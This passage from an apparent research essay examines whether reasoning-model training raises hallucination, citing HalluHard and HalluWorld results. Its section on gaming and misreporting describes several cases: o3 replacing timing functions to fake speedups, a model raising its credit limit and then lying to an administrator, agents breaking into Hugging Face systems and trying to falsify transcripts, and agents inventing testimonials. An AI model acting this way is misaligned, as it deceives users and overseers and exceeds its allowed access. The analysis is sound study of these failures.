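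GPT-5 did far worse on *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a harder test from outside OpenAI. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. Another language model acts as judge, looking up the sources and reading them in full. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For programming, the judge instead looks for invented packages and functions and grades each response as a whole.

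| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | With thinking and web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% | |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without. These rates don't contradict OpenAI's much lower ones, because a true claim still fails here if the cited source doesn't contain it, and the questions were chosen to cover subjects on which little has been written. People with legal questions often ask about such subjects, though, and depend on the citations being right.

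Search eliminated most of GPT-5.2's invented references, but the model still misreported many sources. On questions about research papers, GPT-5.2 with thinking cited a wrong or nonexistent source for 28.1% of its claims without search and 6.4% with it. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Misreported sources are hard for readers to catch because the paper exists and is about the right subject.

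More thinking helped some models and not others. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2%, but the model wrote more at higher settings. The number of claims available to check rose from 1,184 to 1,454, even though the researchers checked at most five per response. Multiplying these counts by the rates gives about 547 hallucinated claims at the lowest setting and 651 at the highest, so a client reading the longer answer would see more false claims despite the slightly lower rate.

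Fan, Delsad and colleagues also gave the models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some obscure and some fictitious. The models tended to abstain on the fictitious items and guess on the obscure ones, perhaps because a faint memory makes a guess seem worthwhile. That fits the guessing argument and means that tests built on invented names may make a model look better at abstaining than it is. GPT-5.2 abstained more with thinking than without it, while DeepSeek's model abstained less.

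Errors early in a conversation also lead to later ones. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later answers, and the hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in the subjects that required citations. In programming it fell, because the questions became narrower. The judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supports a claim, while two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

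*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models in small artificial worlds. The correct answers come from the program that runs each world, so no judge is needed. In one world, a model reads a description of a grid of rooms that contain objects, doors, fire and water, and answers 839 questions about it. OpenAI's reasoning models, from o3-mini to GPT-5.5, hallucinated on 5.0% to 8.1% of the questions, compared with 12.6% for GPT-4o.

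Anthropic's models did about as well without thinking as with it. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error rate of 5.9% without thinking and 6.4% with it. Thinking cut its errors about things directly visible in the description from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its errors about what would happen next from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. On questions that couldn't be answered from what the model had seen, GPT-4o erred only 0.5% of the time, compared with 3.4% for Opus 4.6 and 5.9% for o3-mini, so a model that is better overall can be worse at noticing that it lacks information.

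Some rooms contained notice boards that contradicted what the models had already observed. Liu and colleagues told the models to rely on their own observations, but the models tended to believe the boards. If the same thing happens in conversation, a model that has read a lease may still accept a tenant's mistaken description of it.

### Gaming tests and misreporting results

The o3 system card also covers reward hacking. Before o3's release, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, gave it a range of long technical tasks. According to OpenAI's summary, o3 tried to game the scoring in about 1% of all attempts, and these cases were concentrated in certain tasks. In one task, speeding up a GPU computation, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time. METR saw similar behavior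 in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it isn't limited to one model or company.

The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular task. A rate of 1% would hardly matter to most users, but someone who wanted that computation to run faster would care a great deal about a rate of 5 in 24. Tampering with a timer also affects reports of work, because it gives the user a false measurement.

Apollo Research tested the same models for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by deceiving the people it works for. It gave the models a goal and strongly nudged them to pursue it. In one case, a model was told not to change its limit of 100 computing credits. It raised the limit to 500 and then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original allowance. o3 and o4-mini still scored lower than o1 on these evaluations. Between o1 and o3, false claims about people became more common while scheming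 became rarer, which is hard to explain by a single tendency toward dishonesty that grows with training.

During a security evaluation in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their goal.

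These agents knew that something would score them, as models do in RLVR. Their behavior is consistent with a habit of attending to the grader, but it can't show how the same models advise people. Evidence from settings without a score comes mostly from users' accounts. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a project in which models from several companies worked as agents that could send email. A Claude Opus model wrote that many teachers were already using what it was promoting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and usage figures, and in its chain of thought it mentioned only that the figures were meant to demonstrate relevance.

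Nothing in that setting resembles a program checking an answer. The models could have invented testimonials by imitating marketing emails, which are common in pretraining data. GPT-5 sent only seven emails and made up endorsements in them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. AI Digest suspects that GPT-5 would have gone further if it had sent dozens, as the Claude models did. The samples are too small for the ranking of the companies to mean much.

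User reports show that a behavior exists but not how often it occurs. People are more likely to share a testimonial that a model invented than an accurate email it wrote, and a popular model produces more anecdotes simply because more people use it.

### Why released models can't isolate RLVR

Suppose a developer's new reasoning model hallucinates twice as often as its old one. The developer will usually have changed several other things that are known to affect the rate:

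- **Size.** On the HalluHard questions, the smallest GPT-5 model had a rate of 85.1%, the next 75.9% and the full model 71.8%.
- **Tools.** Web browsing alone cut o3's rate on FActScore from 24.2% to 5.7%, a bigger change than most of the differences between ordinary and reasoning models.
- **Data.** Two models with different pretraining know different facts, and a test such as SimpleQA depends heavily on what a model knows.
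- **Safety training.** OpenAI teaches its reasoning models to consult written policies before they answer. Such training can undo habits that came from RLVR, or hide them on the requests that the policies cover.

The reinforcement learning also mixes verifiable rewards with other kinds, as it did for R1, and companies rarely publish the proportions. Even a perfect comparison between a reasoning model and its predecessor would therefore measure the combined effect of every change in training, including RLVR.

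HalluHard and HalluWorld compare the same model with thinking on and off, so the results don't reflect differences in size, data or safety training. This makes them a good guide for a user choosing a setting. But both modes have usually been through the same reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show a habit that RLVR gave to both.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied released models without controlling the models' data, number of training steps or settings. In the controlled experiments on refusal, RLVR without unanswerable problems made models decline to answer less often. The rise in attempted answers from o1 to o3 looks like the same effect, but it could equally come from a decision by OpenAI to make o3 more forthcoming, and the published figures would be the same in either case.
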